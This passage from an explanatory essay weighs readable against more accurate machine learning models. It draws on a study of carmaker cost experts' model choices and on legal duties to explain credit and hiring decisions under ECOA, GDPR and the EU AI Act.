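Professionals may want a readable model even if it doesn't help them catch errors. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, asked 40 cost experts at a German carmaker which model they would use to estimate how a design change would affect a car's cost. Each expert considered 16 scenarios and knew how accurate each model had been on the company's own data.

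| Model | Average error (normalised) | Explainability rating (out of 7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past products | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Boosted ensemble | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

The experts passed over the most accurate model about three quarters of the time. They chose linear regression most often, though its error was about a quarter higher than the ensemble's.

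Hammann and Wouters expected explainability to matter more under task uncertainty, the gap between the information people need for a task and the information they have. Uncertainty should make people want to question the model, vary its assumptions and adjust its results. The experts did give explainability more weight when a project was unpredictable or at an early stage. One said, "There is no need to calculate down on the last penny" when everything will soon change.

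The experts also cared more about explainability when the estimated cost was 20% above target than when it was 5% above. If a model is off by 6%, a predicted 5% overrun may not be an overrun at all, so accuracy matters when the gap is small. A 20% overrun is a problem even if the estimate is somewhat wrong, and colleagues will want to know what is causing it.

The study recorded the experts' preferences but didn't check whether the models they chose led to better decisions. Most of the experts were also new to machine learning, so some may have favoured familiar methods such as case-based reasoning, which resembles the company's usual approach when an earlier version of a car exists. Still, their reasons show a benefit that the 50-error calculation leaves out. They had to defend their estimates to other departments and revise them as designs changed, and an accurate number without reasons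 would have helped little with either.

### Reasons the law requires

Sometimes an organisation owes people reasons for its decisions, whether or not giving reasons improves those decisions. In 2019 Apple's credit card business faced accusations of sexism after it refused to raise a woman's credit limit, although her husband's was 20 times as high. According to INSEAD Knowledge, representatives of the business reportedly said they didn't know why and that it was "just the algorithm".

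The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to be able to explain why they refused someone credit, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to be able to explain how they used a candidate's data in a hiring decision. INSEAD Knowledge concludes that readable models are the only option where such duties apply. That seems too strong, because the lender only has to explain one decision at a time, and a program can sometimes compute an exact explanation of a black box's decision, such as the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have reversed a refusal. But the lender has to make sure the explanation is true of the model and gives the information the law requires. With a short scorecard, the lender can read the reasons directly from the applicant's points.

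The EU's AI Act classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and a person must be able to oversee them. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that are based on high-risk systems and seriously affect them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act doesn't require the model to be readable.
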